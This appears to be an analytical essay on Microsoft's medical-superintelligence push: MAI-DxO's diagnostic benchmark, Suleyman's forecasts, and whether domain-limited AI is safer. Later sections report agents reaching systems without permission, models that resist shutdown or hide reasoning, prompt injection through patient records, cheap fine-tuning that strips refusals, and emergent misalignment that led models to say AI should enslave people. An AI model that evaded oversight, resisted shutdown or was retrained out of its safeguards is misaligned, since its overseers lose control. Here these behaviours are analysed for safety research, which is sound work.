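The second premise makes two claims. The evidence for breadth is good, because the NEJM cases come from many specialities and a system that knew only a few of them could not have scored above 80%. The evidence for depth is weak, because no group of specialists took part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cases fall equally into ten specialities, and that a specialist is right 90% of the time in their own field and 20% elsewhere. Over the whole series, that specialist would average:

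0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 20% = 27%

A system that scored 83% in every speciality would be about three times as accurate overall as any of these doctors. But it would be less accurate than the right specialist in all ten fields, and a hospital that sent each patient to the right specialist would reach 90%. So a system can be "better than any individual physician" and still make diagnosis less accurate in a good hospital.

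The third premise has mixed support. Better base models raised MAI-DxO's accuracy on the NEJM cases. DonanımHaber reports that the researchers started when GPT-4.1 was among the most advanced models, and that they say combining agents still has an advantage with stronger models. That seems right for the NEJM cases, if savings count as well as accuracy, but not for the emergency cases.

Suleyman has nevertheless said that orchestration is "what's going to drive us closer to medical superintelligence", as quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft's new AI can be 4x more accurate and 20% cheaper*. Microsoft's own later results suggest that the base models, most of which come from other companies, contribute at least as much.

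Higher scores on SDBench would not show that MAI-DxO's lead over doctors extends to the rest of medicine, because the study covers no treatment, procedures or long-term care. The 63-year-old woman's case ended when MAI-DxO named Erdheim-Chester disease. Someone had to take the tissue sample, and after the diagnosis her doctors would have had to choose a treatment, perhaps a drug that blocks the mutated BRAF protein. They would also have had to watch for side effects, which can include new skin tumours, and decide every few months whether to continue.

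King and Nori accept part of this point. They write that clinical roles are "much broader than simply making a diagnosis", and mention handling ambiguity and earning patients' trust. "Diagnostic superintelligence" would have matched their evidence better. Language models may well be good at planning treatment too, and the Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess preprint found that one did well at it on written cases. MAI-DxO has not been tested on this, so its results don't support the word "near" in the conclusion.

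### One doctor or a hospital

Nori and colleagues ask whether researchers should compare such systems with individual physicians or with "entire hospital-like teams of generalists and specialists". Doctors normally rely on referrals, which a test against a lone doctor leaves out. Comparing the software with a hospital puts it at a disadvantage, because a hospital can also examine patients, operate and wait to see what happens.

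Microsoft's October 2026 definition makes clear that the comparison is with a hospital, or even the whole health system. SDBench cannot show that a system has reached that standard. Its correct answers to the NEJM cases are the diagnoses the patients' hospital teams reached, so a perfect score would only equal those teams. A system could still do better by reaching the same diagnosis sooner or with fewer tests. Microsoft could check for the latter by pricing the tests the patients' doctors ordered and comparing the total with the cost of MAI-DxO's tests.

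### The MAI Superintelligence Team

Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team on 6 November 2025 and leads it. Axios reported in *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) that Karén Simonyan, Microsoft AI's chief scientist, and other senior researchers shifted their work to it. Suleyman calls the team's goal "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that serves people and is mostly limited to particular fields. In an essay, he names medicine as one of three uses, along with AI companions and clean energy.

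Microsoft could form the team because its relationship with OpenAI had changed. Fortune (2025) reported that their earlier agreement barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own and limited how much computation it could use to train a model. MAI-DxO suited those limits because it needs no new model. The new team can train large models of its own. Suleyman told Reuters that Microsoft would invest "a lot of money", though Reuters noted doubts about whether such teams, including those at Meta and Safe Superintelligence, can deliver without new breakthroughs.

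### Copilot Health

In March 2026 Microsoft introduced Copilot Health, a consumer service that combines and explains a person's health records, laboratory results and wearable data. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Pushes Toward ‘Medical Superintelligence’ in Healthcare* reports the service accepts data from more than 50 devices and over 50,000 American hospitals. The United States has only about 6,000 hospitals, so the second figure presumably includes clinics and other providers. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* says a preview is open to American subscribers to Microsoft 365 Personal, Family and Premium.

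Microsoft says that Copilot Health is not intended to deliver clinical diagnoses, but also describes it as an early step towards medical superintelligence. The two statements are compatible, since a product can start with modest tasks. But MAI-DxO's scores don't show how well Copilot Health works, because they measure only diagnosis, which Copilot Health is not intended to provide. The disclaimer also has limited effect on users, since someone who uploads an abnormal blood test and asks what it means wants something very close to a diagnosis.

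Microsoft AI says that hundreds of clinicians and outside reviewers have informed the product's development, and that its processes are certified to ISO/IEC 42001. That standard covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, not whether the medical answers are right.

### The model with the Mayo Clinic

On 2 June 2026 Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, announced that they would build a model specifically for healthcare. The Mayo Clinic says it will contribute its doctors' expertise and clinical data with identifying details removed, including records of the same patients over time. Mayo will own the model and use it first in its own clinical work. Microsoft plans to offer it to other organisations later through its Azure cloud service.

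*People are flooding AI chatbots with health questions* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the partners also hope to build an assistant for Mayo's patients, and that the model could improve Copilot's answers on health. Mayo has already made smaller models for tasks such as detecting heart disease. Neither side would say how much it was spending.

Microsoft could combine this approach with MAI-DxO by running the panel on the Mayo model. The long-term records could also supply data on what happened to patients after the diagnosis, which SDBench lacks.

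But learning from such records is difficult. Doctors tend to give the strongest treatments to the sickest patients, so a model may associate a treatment with death even when it helps. A model that learns to predict what Mayo's doctors wrote will also mostly learn to imitate them. To surpass the best health systems, as the October definition requires, it would have to learn from how patients fared, and randomised trials would have to confirm that its choices were better than the doctors'.

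### Suleyman's forecasts

Suleyman has made several predictions, and none has come due.

| Date of forecast | What he expected |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Medical superintelligence "in the next few years" |
| November 2025 | A "line of sight" to it in two to three years |
| June 2026 | "Many years" before the Mayo model is reliable enough for high-stakes questions and consumers |
| October 2026 | A release of the Mayo model, and the brink of a breakthrough with medical records, in 2027 |
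| October 2026 | Health models better by an order of magnitude within 24 to 36 months |

Techeconomy reported a forecast that Microsoft would have a "line of sight" to medical superintelligence by late 2027 or late 2028. This means only that Microsoft will see how to reach the goal by then, so the forecast would be hard to prove wrong.

The forecasts for the Mayo model differ but may be compatible. The Mayo Clinic's announcement gives no release date and quotes Suleyman saying that "frontier medical intelligence is around the corner", while Duffy reports his estimate of many years. Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026) later gave 2027 as the launch year. A first version could reach Mayo's staff in 2027 and still need years of work before patients could rely on it.

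Suleyman's reasoning for 2027 depends on a cycle in which, as Punto Informatico describes it, a company puts a model into use, finds where it fails, fixes the faults and repeats. He says this worked for chatbots and programming and will work next for medical records and decision support. Programming provides faster feedback than medicine because a computer can run new code and report an error within seconds. In the AMIE study, researchers waited eight weeks before settling each patient's final diagnosis. Outside such studies, many patients who recover never report it. The cycle should work better for predicting how an illness will develop, which Suleyman also expects, because later records often show what happened.

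Inc. Russia reports the forecast of a tenfold improvement by October 2028 or October 2029 without saying what would improve. Accuracy cannot rise tenfold from 83.2%. A tenfold cut in errors would lower MAI-DxO's error rate from 16.8% to about 1.7%. That may be achievable on the NEJM cases, but the reference diagnoses for the emergency cases are not reliable enough to confirm it. A tenfold cut in cost would lower the most accurate version's bill from $5,431 to about $540, enough for one visit and a few inexpensive tests.

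### An open ambition or an advertisement

Microsoft benefits from the term even if it never builds such a system. It already sells dictation and radiology tools to hospitals, and Infobae reports that Suleyman wants an advantage over laboratories that focus on general models. According to Mediafax, King told the *Financial Times* that the technology could become the new front door to healthcare. Both the June 2025 post and Suleyman's November essay end with an invitation to apply for jobs.

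The emphasis on orchestration also suited Microsoft's position in 2025, when it owned the orchestration layer but OpenAI owned the best base model. Suleyman told Kantrowitz that as AI models become interchangeable, "all the value will be added in that final layer of orchestration" and in building it into products. Microsoft's position gave him a reason to favour this prediction, though that doesn't make it wrong.

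Microsoft still has reasonable grounds for announcing the goal. King argues that demand for medical expertise is outgrowing the supply, and a system that matched good specialists could help people who now wait months to see one. Suleyman writes that he published his plans to start a discussion with regulators, other researchers and the public. If Microsoft is right about what is coming, hospitals and medical schools need years to prepare, and announcing the goal now gives them more time. Outsiders can also hold a company to a public goal, but only if the company keeps the definition fixed.

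Outside experts have commented more on the study than on the phrase "medical superintelligence." Eric Topol praised the 2025 results and David Sontag was cautious about them, but neither endorsed or rejected the idea that medical superintelligence is close.

Microsoft calls MAI-DxO a step toward medical superintelligence and does not claim to have achieved it. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, has sharply criticized claims of this type. Windows Central quotes him as having dismissed AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

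## Whether superintelligence in one domain is safer than general agents

Microsoft presents its focus on medicine as a safety measure as well as a useful goal. Suleyman argues that a series of domain-specific superintelligences would pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges" than one system meant to outdo people at everything. Alignment means giving an AI system aims compatible with human interests, and containment means keeping it under control whatever its aims. His *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) offers domain-specific systems as the alternative to one that "can endlessly improve and run away with itself".

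His proposal limits both the subjects a system covers and what it may do without approval. Most arguments for and against such systems depend mainly on one of these limits, so it helps to consider the two limits separately.

### A narrow domain and low autonomy

An automated insulin pump has a narrow domain and a lot of autonomy. It reads the patient's blood sugar every few minutes and adjusts the dose without waiting for approval. A chatbot with no access to other software can discuss almost anything but can only write text. A general agent has both a broad domain and a lot of autonomy.

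A pilot scheme in Utah shows why limiting an AI system to a narrow domain is not enough to make it safe. According to TechTarget's *Mayo Clinic, Microsoft join forces on frontier health AI model*, the scheme is testing a system from Doctronic that renews prescriptions autonomously. Doctors agreed with the system in 91% of the cases they reviewed. Some of the disagreements may have been reasonable differences of opinion, but a domain limit would not have prevented any that were mistakes, because they happened within the domain. Requiring a doctor to sign each renewal could have caught them.

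MAI-DxO's instructions confine it to diagnosis. In SDBench it chooses every question and test by itself, though nothing it orders affects a real person. In the planned hospital study, doctors will still decide what happens. A hospital could later let the same software place orders directly, which would sharply increase the software's autonomy without changing the model or its domain.

### What Suleyman would restrict

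Suleyman mainly fears a system that keeps improving itself and knows every part of science and society. He writes that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to keep such a system under control forever, and says he has met nobody with a reassuring answer. He proposes building systems for particular problems instead, "with real restrictions on autonomy".

He doesn't explain in detail how a narrow domain lowers the risk. The most plausible explanation is that a system built only to diagnose patients doesn't need money, extra computers or copies of itself, and its developers can test it against a well-defined task. But his argument depends mostly on the limit on autonomy. A medical system that could retrain itself without supervision would raise the problem he describes much more than a general system that only answered questions.

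Suleyman's essay ends with the hope that limited systems can avoid some of the risks. That claim is much easier to defend than the stronger one in DonanımHaber's *Microsoft, doktorları geride bırakacak "tıbbi süper zeka" ekibi kurdu*, which describes Microsoft's goal as specialist models that reach superhuman performance without posing a risk to humanity's survival.

Some of Suleyman's examples are broad. He wants an AI companion that helps everyone learn, act and be productive, which is about as broad as an ordinary chatbot. His clean-energy example covers new materials, supply chains and fusion power.

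Microsoft also makes products that are not confined to one domain. The Decoder's *Build 2026* reported that the company introduced seven models at its 2026 Build conference, including a general reasoning model called MAI-Thinking-1, along with Scout, an office agent that runs continuously in the background. Suleyman called the models "the basic building blocks of a superintelligence", according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO*. Microsoft controls Scout by limiting its autonomy rather than confining it to a narrow domain. It restricts the agent's access rights, runs its code in an isolated environment and requires human approval for sensitive actions.

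Microsoft accepts that safety may require trade-offs. When its superintelligence team launched, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the team would put human control ahead of maximum capability. In September 2026, the company published a draft code of conduct for its models. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that Microsoft is prepared to compromise on generality, autonomy or capability.

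### Drexler, Aguirre and Bengio

Researchers outside Microsoft have made more detailed cases for limited systems. The engineer Eric Drexler set out one of the earliest in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that people could get the benefits of very capable AI from a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. Some services would help design better ones, so progress could still be fast without any single system needing long-term goals of its own.

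In a hospital built this way, one service might describe a scan, another might estimate the probability of each disease, and another might check a prescription for dangerous drug combinations. Each would stop after delivering its result. Drexler expected this design to lower the risk because planning beyond a short task would do little to help a service complete it, and because separate systems can check one another. He also argued that developers could make secret cooperation between the systems difficult by giving them different training and information.

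In the preprint, one model plays all five of MAI-DxO's simulated doctors. They resemble Drexler's AI services, but a mistaken belief or harmful aim in that model would be present in every role. A hospital that wanted the protection Drexler describes would need separate models for at least some of the checks.

Drexler's tasks are narrow, but together they could cover everything people do. His argument depends on dividing the work and bounding each task, and doesn't require limiting AI to medicine. He accepted that someone could still build a dangerous general agent, but thought that a world with strong AI services for security could withstand it.

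Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, puts systems with only one of the three among the least problematic. His example of a capable but narrow system is AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. Systems with two are more useful and riskier. He would forbid systems with all three until their developers can guarantee that the systems are secure.

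In Aguirre's scheme, the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy, so removing any one of them avoids it. A narrow system lacks the range of skills it would need to escape control, and a system without autonomy can't use those skills on its own. Medical superintelligence would be highly intelligent, and it would also need to be fairly general, because medicine includes chemistry, statistics, law and human behaviour. Its autonomy would therefore be the property to watch most closely.

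Aguirre also sets a demanding standard for controlling any system that acts by itself. He wants a number for the probability of a failure and a good reason to believe that number. Nobody has anything like this for a medical language model, and the supervised AMIE chats were far too few to provide it. Aguirre hopes mathematical proof will eventually provide stronger assurance, and says it already works for short programs and simple properties, such as whether a person can shut the program down.

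Aguirre would still give medical researchers powerful AI tools. He admits that cures would come later than with a general system and calls this a real drawback. He thinks the delay is worth accepting because people can build the riskier system later, once they know how to do it safely, but may not be able to undo a disaster.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed removing agency itself in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that proposes theories to explain the available data and another that uses those theories to answer questions. It would report probabilities and have no goals in the world. Nor would it settle on its favourite theory. It would average over all of them:

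P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

The Σ means the system adds up this product for every theory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient has a 70% chance of IgG4-related disease and a 30% chance of an infection that looks like it. Steroids, a standard treatment for IgG4-related disease, would seriously harm 2% of patients who have it but 40% of those with the infection. The overall risk of serious harm is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.40, or about 13%. A calculation based only on the more likely disease would give 2%.

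Bengio and colleagues also propose using such a system as a guardrail for other AI. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm, and ordinary software would block the action if the estimate were too high. With a limit of 5%, the software would block the steroids in this example until another test was done.

The Scientist AI could answer questions about any subject, so its safety comes entirely from low autonomy. That makes it almost the opposite of an insulin pump. It was a research plan when the paper appeared. A developer could undermine its safety simply by asking it which action would best achieve some goal, carrying out the answer and repeating. MAI-DxO's control steps do something similar when they turn a model's text into a series of test orders. Bengio and colleagues recognise that people could build agents from non-agentic parts, so their plan also needs rules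 about how people use the system.

Real incidents now support the concern about autonomy. In 2026, general agents reached external computer systems without permission. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* quotes Suleyman calling one of these incidents, a July attack, "a warning shot."

### Why tools tend to become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that competition would lead people to abandon limits on AI autonomy. A "tool AI", in his usage, only gives information and leaves every action to a person. Letting the system act directly avoids the cost and delay of involving that person. Gwern argued that agents can also become more capable because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use their computing time.

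Sequential diagnosis, in which a doctor picks each test after seeing the last result, is useful because it can require far fewer tests. If there are 1,024 possible diseases and each test halves the remaining group, with a different test needed for each group, the doctor needs ten tests. Ordering in advance every test that might become relevant would take 1,023. A system that does sequential diagnosis well is already closer to an agent than one that reads a finished file.

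A person could still approve each choice, and in hospitals this would add little delay. MAI-DxO made five requests in the Erdheim-Chester case before naming the disease. If a doctor spent two minutes checking each one, the investigation would take ten minutes longer, while a real biopsy result can take days. Gwern's argument about speed applies much more strongly to financial trading, where a one-second delay can cost the whole profit.

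The law also works against him, because a product that acts without a health professional could not qualify for the American exemption described earlier. A company selling to hospitals therefore has a commercial reason to keep a professional involved.

Human review would be harder to provide in consumer products. Suleyman said Microsoft wants to give the most accurate and ultimately cheapest advice possible, Infobae reports. At two minutes each, checking the 50 million health queries that reach Copilot and Bing each day would take about 1.7 million hours, or more than 200,000 clinicians working eight-hour shifts. Nobody will pay for that, so Microsoft would have to restrict what the product does, reserve human checks for the riskiest queries, or let it advise people unsupervised.

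Suleyman acknowledges a version of Gwern's problem. He writes that less safe kinds of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely, and that companies and governments will need to coordinate to overcome this. So even if Microsoft's limits make its own systems safer, they don't protect anyone from a competitor's general agent.

Gwern's argument is mostly about autonomy. A narrow agent can easily beat a general one at a narrow job, as chess programs do. To show that limiting a system to medicine would also fail, critics need to argue separately that good medicine depends on knowledge from outside medicine.

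### How much general ability a medical system needs

The hand-sanitizer case supports this argument. Solving it required knowing that hospital wards have sanitizer dispensers, that the product contains alcohol, and that someone in withdrawal might drink it. Little of this is strictly medical. Knowledge of local animals and farm work would help with the case of the man in Argentina with failing lungs. A model trained only on medical textbooks would have missed some of these connections.

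Microsoft's own results support the same conclusion, because general language models account for most of MAI-DxO's accuracy. This doesn't prove that a medical model would do worse, since Microsoft hasn't published any test of MAI-DxO running on one.

Other groups have compared specialised medical models with general ones, and the results depend on the task. *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), by Sellergren and colleagues at Google, describes giving extra medical training to Gemma 3, a general model. On questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, the training raised the score of the version with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from 74.9% to 87.7%. DeepSeek R1, a much larger general model, still scored up to three points higher. A small model that performs nearly as well as a large one matters to a hospital that wants to run the model on its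 own computers.

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., 2025) compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two assistants sold for clinical use, with general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 1,000 exam questions and health conversations. The general models did better, and GPT-5 ranked first. The clinical tools look up medical literature, so a doctor may still prefer them for their references, which an exam score doesn't measure.

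Researchers from the same New York hospital system got the opposite result on a different kind of task. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (2025), Jiang and colleagues trained models on the hospital's records and tested them on predicting events such as a patient's return within 30 days. After the same further training for these tasks, a specialised model with one billion parameters beat general models up to 70 times its size. Internet text contains very little about which patients return to a particular hospital.

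Even that specialised model was trained mostly on general text. Its training data included 80 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from clinical records and 627 billion from the internet, so clinical text made up 11%. The model needed the internet text to learn how language works.

In a blind comparison from 2026, doctors rated Google's AI co-clinician above GPT-5.4, The Decoder reported. The co-clinician is a specialised system, but Google's medical systems have usually run on its general-purpose Gemini models, so the result probably favours adapting a strong general model over building one trained only on medicine.

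Removing general knowledge would probably lower accuracy on the type of diagnosis in SDBench. But a specialised model may cost less and do better at predicting readmissions or deaths, and a hospital could restrict that model quite tightly without making its predictions any worse.

### Narrow systems that can still do harm

A system confined to biomedicine could also help someone make a weapon. Urbina and colleagues demonstrated this in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022). Their company used a program that proposed new drug molecules and penalised toxic ones. For a security conference, the researchers changed the program to reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours, it listed 40,000 molecules that scored above their threshold for toxicity and desired activity, including the nerve agent VX. They made none of the molecules, and turning a predicted molecule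 into a usable weapon would take much more work.

The program was narrow and had almost no autonomy, so it would have passed both of Suleyman's tests. Its deep skill made it dangerous as well as useful for finding drugs. A medical superintelligence would have far more of that skill and could explain its results to someone with no training in chemistry.

Aguirre also discusses this risk. He notes that someone with enough money can already try to hire chemists for a criminal project, but they are hard to find and persuade. A capable AI tool could remove that obstacle. He thinks improved versions of today's safeguards may be enough while a responsible company controls access, but not once a company releases a powerful model for anyone to modify.

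Microsoft's draft code addresses misuse by forbidding certain outcomes in every field. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* lists weapons capable of mass harm among the code's absolute constraints, which override instructions from businesses and users. This protects people better than restricting a system to medicine could, because the dangerous knowledge is part of medicine.

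### Where a developer can place the limit

MAI-DxO is domain-specific almost entirely because of how Microsoft uses the underlying model, GPT-5. The system's prompts confine GPT-5 to diagnosis, but the same model can write software or discuss tax law with different prompts.

A prompt is also the weakest place for a limit. A patient's message or an old record may contain text that the model mistakes for an instruction, and someone could put it there deliberately. The Decoder observed that earlier agent systems had consistently failed where language models meet outside data. Three other places offer more protection:

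| Where the limit is | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer leaves out unwanted subjects | The model never learns them | It may lose useful general knowledge |
| Model's weights | Further training teaches refusal or forgetting | General ability mostly survives | More training can often undo it |
| Allowed actions | Separate software blocks everything except listed actions | It works whatever the model writes | It does not control how people use the answers |

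(Weights are another name for the model's parameters, which training adjusts.)

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text about potentially dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material, even with 300 million tokens of it, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt.

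That method is harder to apply to medicine. A doctor treating an outbreak needs to know how an infection spreads and which drugs it resists, and a filter would remove some of this information. O'Brien and colleagues' finding about unrelated abilities doesn't show how much a medical model would lose.

Limits trained into a model's weights are easier to add and easier to remove. In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues broke the refusals of an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, with ten harmful examples and less than $0.20 of further training. Newer models and services have stronger defences, but the weakness still matters for any company that lets customers retrain its models. The Decoder reports that developers can adjust the weights of the new MAI models themselves.

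Microsoft's code will become this kind of limit once the company trains models on it, which Suleyman told Reuters would happen after six weeks of public comment. According to press reports, its rules restrict autonomy and certain kinds of harm but don't confine a model to one subject. A model must not resist shutdown, expand its own goals or hide its reasoning from reviewers, and it should fail a task that it can't complete within the rules. A hospital could add its own rule limiting the model to medicine, because the code puts the policies of the organisation using the model above the wishes of individual users.

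The code covers only Microsoft's in-house models, so it would not have applied to the OpenAI models used for MAI-DxO's best results. Microsoft could still build some of the same rules into its own control steps.

Limits on actions suit the present system best. If the hospital's software only lets MAI-DxO suggest tests, the system can't order a biopsy, regardless of its confidence or what its base model has learned. The limit also stays in place when Microsoft swaps GPT-5 for a newer model. But someone has to maintain it, because each new connection, such as to the pharmacy or the appointment system, adds actions that the software must allow or block.

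Neither the Mayo Clinic nor Microsoft has said which kind of limit their planned model will use. Mayo Clinic calls it "purpose-built for healthcare" and plans for it to support the broadest scope of clinical reasoning, and TechTarget reports that it will train on diverse clinical data. Clinical records alone would probably not teach it enough language, so the partners will very likely start from a general model or mix in a lot of general text, as Jiang and colleagues did. The resulting model would have extra medical skill but might know as much about other subjects as a general model does.

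The clearest limit so far is that customers outside Mayo would use the model through Microsoft's cloud service without receiving its weights, so they could not easily remove the safeguards. Microsoft AI also expects the model to improve Copilot Health, where doctors won't read every answer. Its safety there could not be judged well from its low autonomy at Mayo.

### Narrow training with broad effects

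Training on medical material can change how a model behaves on other subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues found a similar effect after further training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a set of open-ended questions unrelated to programming. Its answers included the claim that AI should enslave people.

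Turner, Soligo and colleagues repeated the experiment with medical advice in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). It worked as follows:

1. They took ordinary models and trained them further on answers to medical questions that sounded helpful but contained harmful advice. Other versions received risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports.
2. They asked the trained models general questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world.
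3. Another language model scored each answer for coherence and for how far it conflicted with human interests.

Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned. More than 99% were coherent, so the training had not simply broken the models. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

The same group looked for the reason in *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy* (2025). They could train a model to give bad advice only about medicine, but they had to penalise it whenever its answers on other subjects changed. Without the penalty, training moved the model towards general misbehaviour, which needed a smaller and more stable change to the weights. "Give harmful advice" seems to be easier for a model to learn than "give harmful advice about medicine and behave well otherwise".

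*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., OpenAI, 2025) gives a compatible explanation. Training a model on bad answers strengthened a pattern of internal activity that the researchers linked to immoral characters in its original training text. Training it on a few hundred good answers was enough to restore normal behaviour, which suggests that developers can repair the problem if they notice it.

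The Mayo model is unlikely to go wrong in this way by accident. Hospital records contain mistakes, but most entries are sensible, and doctors wrote them to help patients. The researchers' training answers were all harmful. Intent also seems to matter, because the broad misbehaviour did not appear when Betley and colleagues presented the flawed code as examples for a security class. More realistic worries are that someone deliberately tampers with the model or that a customer retrains it on badly chosen answers.

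These experiments also suggest that medical models need testing outside medicine as well. A developer who retrained a model on clinical data and checked only its diagnoses could miss a change that showed up when a nurse asked it for help with a computer problem. Training a general model on a narrow task adds a skill without isolating it from the model's other behavior. Limits on actions would still reduce the damage, because a hostile answer is less dangerous from a system that can only suggest diagnostic tests.

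### Lost skills and shared mistakes

A medical system that works as intended, with a narrow domain and no autonomy, can still make doctors worse at their jobs. Budzyń and colleagues reported possible evidence of this in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). Doctors use colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres had introduced a program that marks suspicious growths on the video.

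The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that doctors did without the program, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Because the study was observational, something else may have changed at the same time, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to the program's help and paid less attention when it was off, which might be easier to reverse. Either way, the patients they examined without the program were probably worse off.

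The finding matters for the safety argument because a polyp detector is about as limited as medical AI can be. It marks spots on a screen and leaves everything else to the doctor, so making it narrower or less autonomous would not prevent this harm.

Skill loss also weakens the protection that low autonomy gives. Suppose a system is wrong in 17 of 100 cases and the supervising doctor catches half of those errors, so eight or nine get through. If years of relying on the system mean the doctor catches only a quarter, about 13 get through, even though a human still approves every decision. A hospital that relies on such approval would have to keep its doctors in practice, for instance by having them write down their own diagnosis before they see the system's, and regularly check how many errors they catch.

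Under Microsoft's draft code, its models should discourage excessive dependence and emotional attachment, according to InfoCom. One proposed test checks whether a model declines to make a high-stakes personal decision for someone. These measures may help members of the public who use a chatbot, but they are less suited to a doctor who consults an accurate tool 30 times a day because the hospital bought it for that purpose.

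The other problem arises when many hospitals use the same system. If two doctors each miss a disease 20% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, a second opinion cuts the misses to 4%. The second opinion doesn't help if both doctors follow the same model and it misses the disease in 20% of patients. First opinions are equally accurate in both cases, so a benchmark score would not reveal the difference. The model would also miss the same kind of patient everywhere, perhaps people with an unusual form of the disease, who could visit several hospitals and get the same wrong diagnosis.

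Buying models from different companies protects against shared errors less than one might hope. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test results, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even when they came from different developers.

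A successful medical superintelligence could make shared blind spots a bigger problem than a market of general chatbots would. If the Mayo model became clearly the best and hospitals around the world used it through Microsoft's cloud, one blind spot would affect all of them at once. Researchers could look for blind spots by comparing the cases that different systems and doctors get wrong. Microsoft could start by publishing which of SDBench's 304 NEJM cases each base model missed and which of those the doctors solved.
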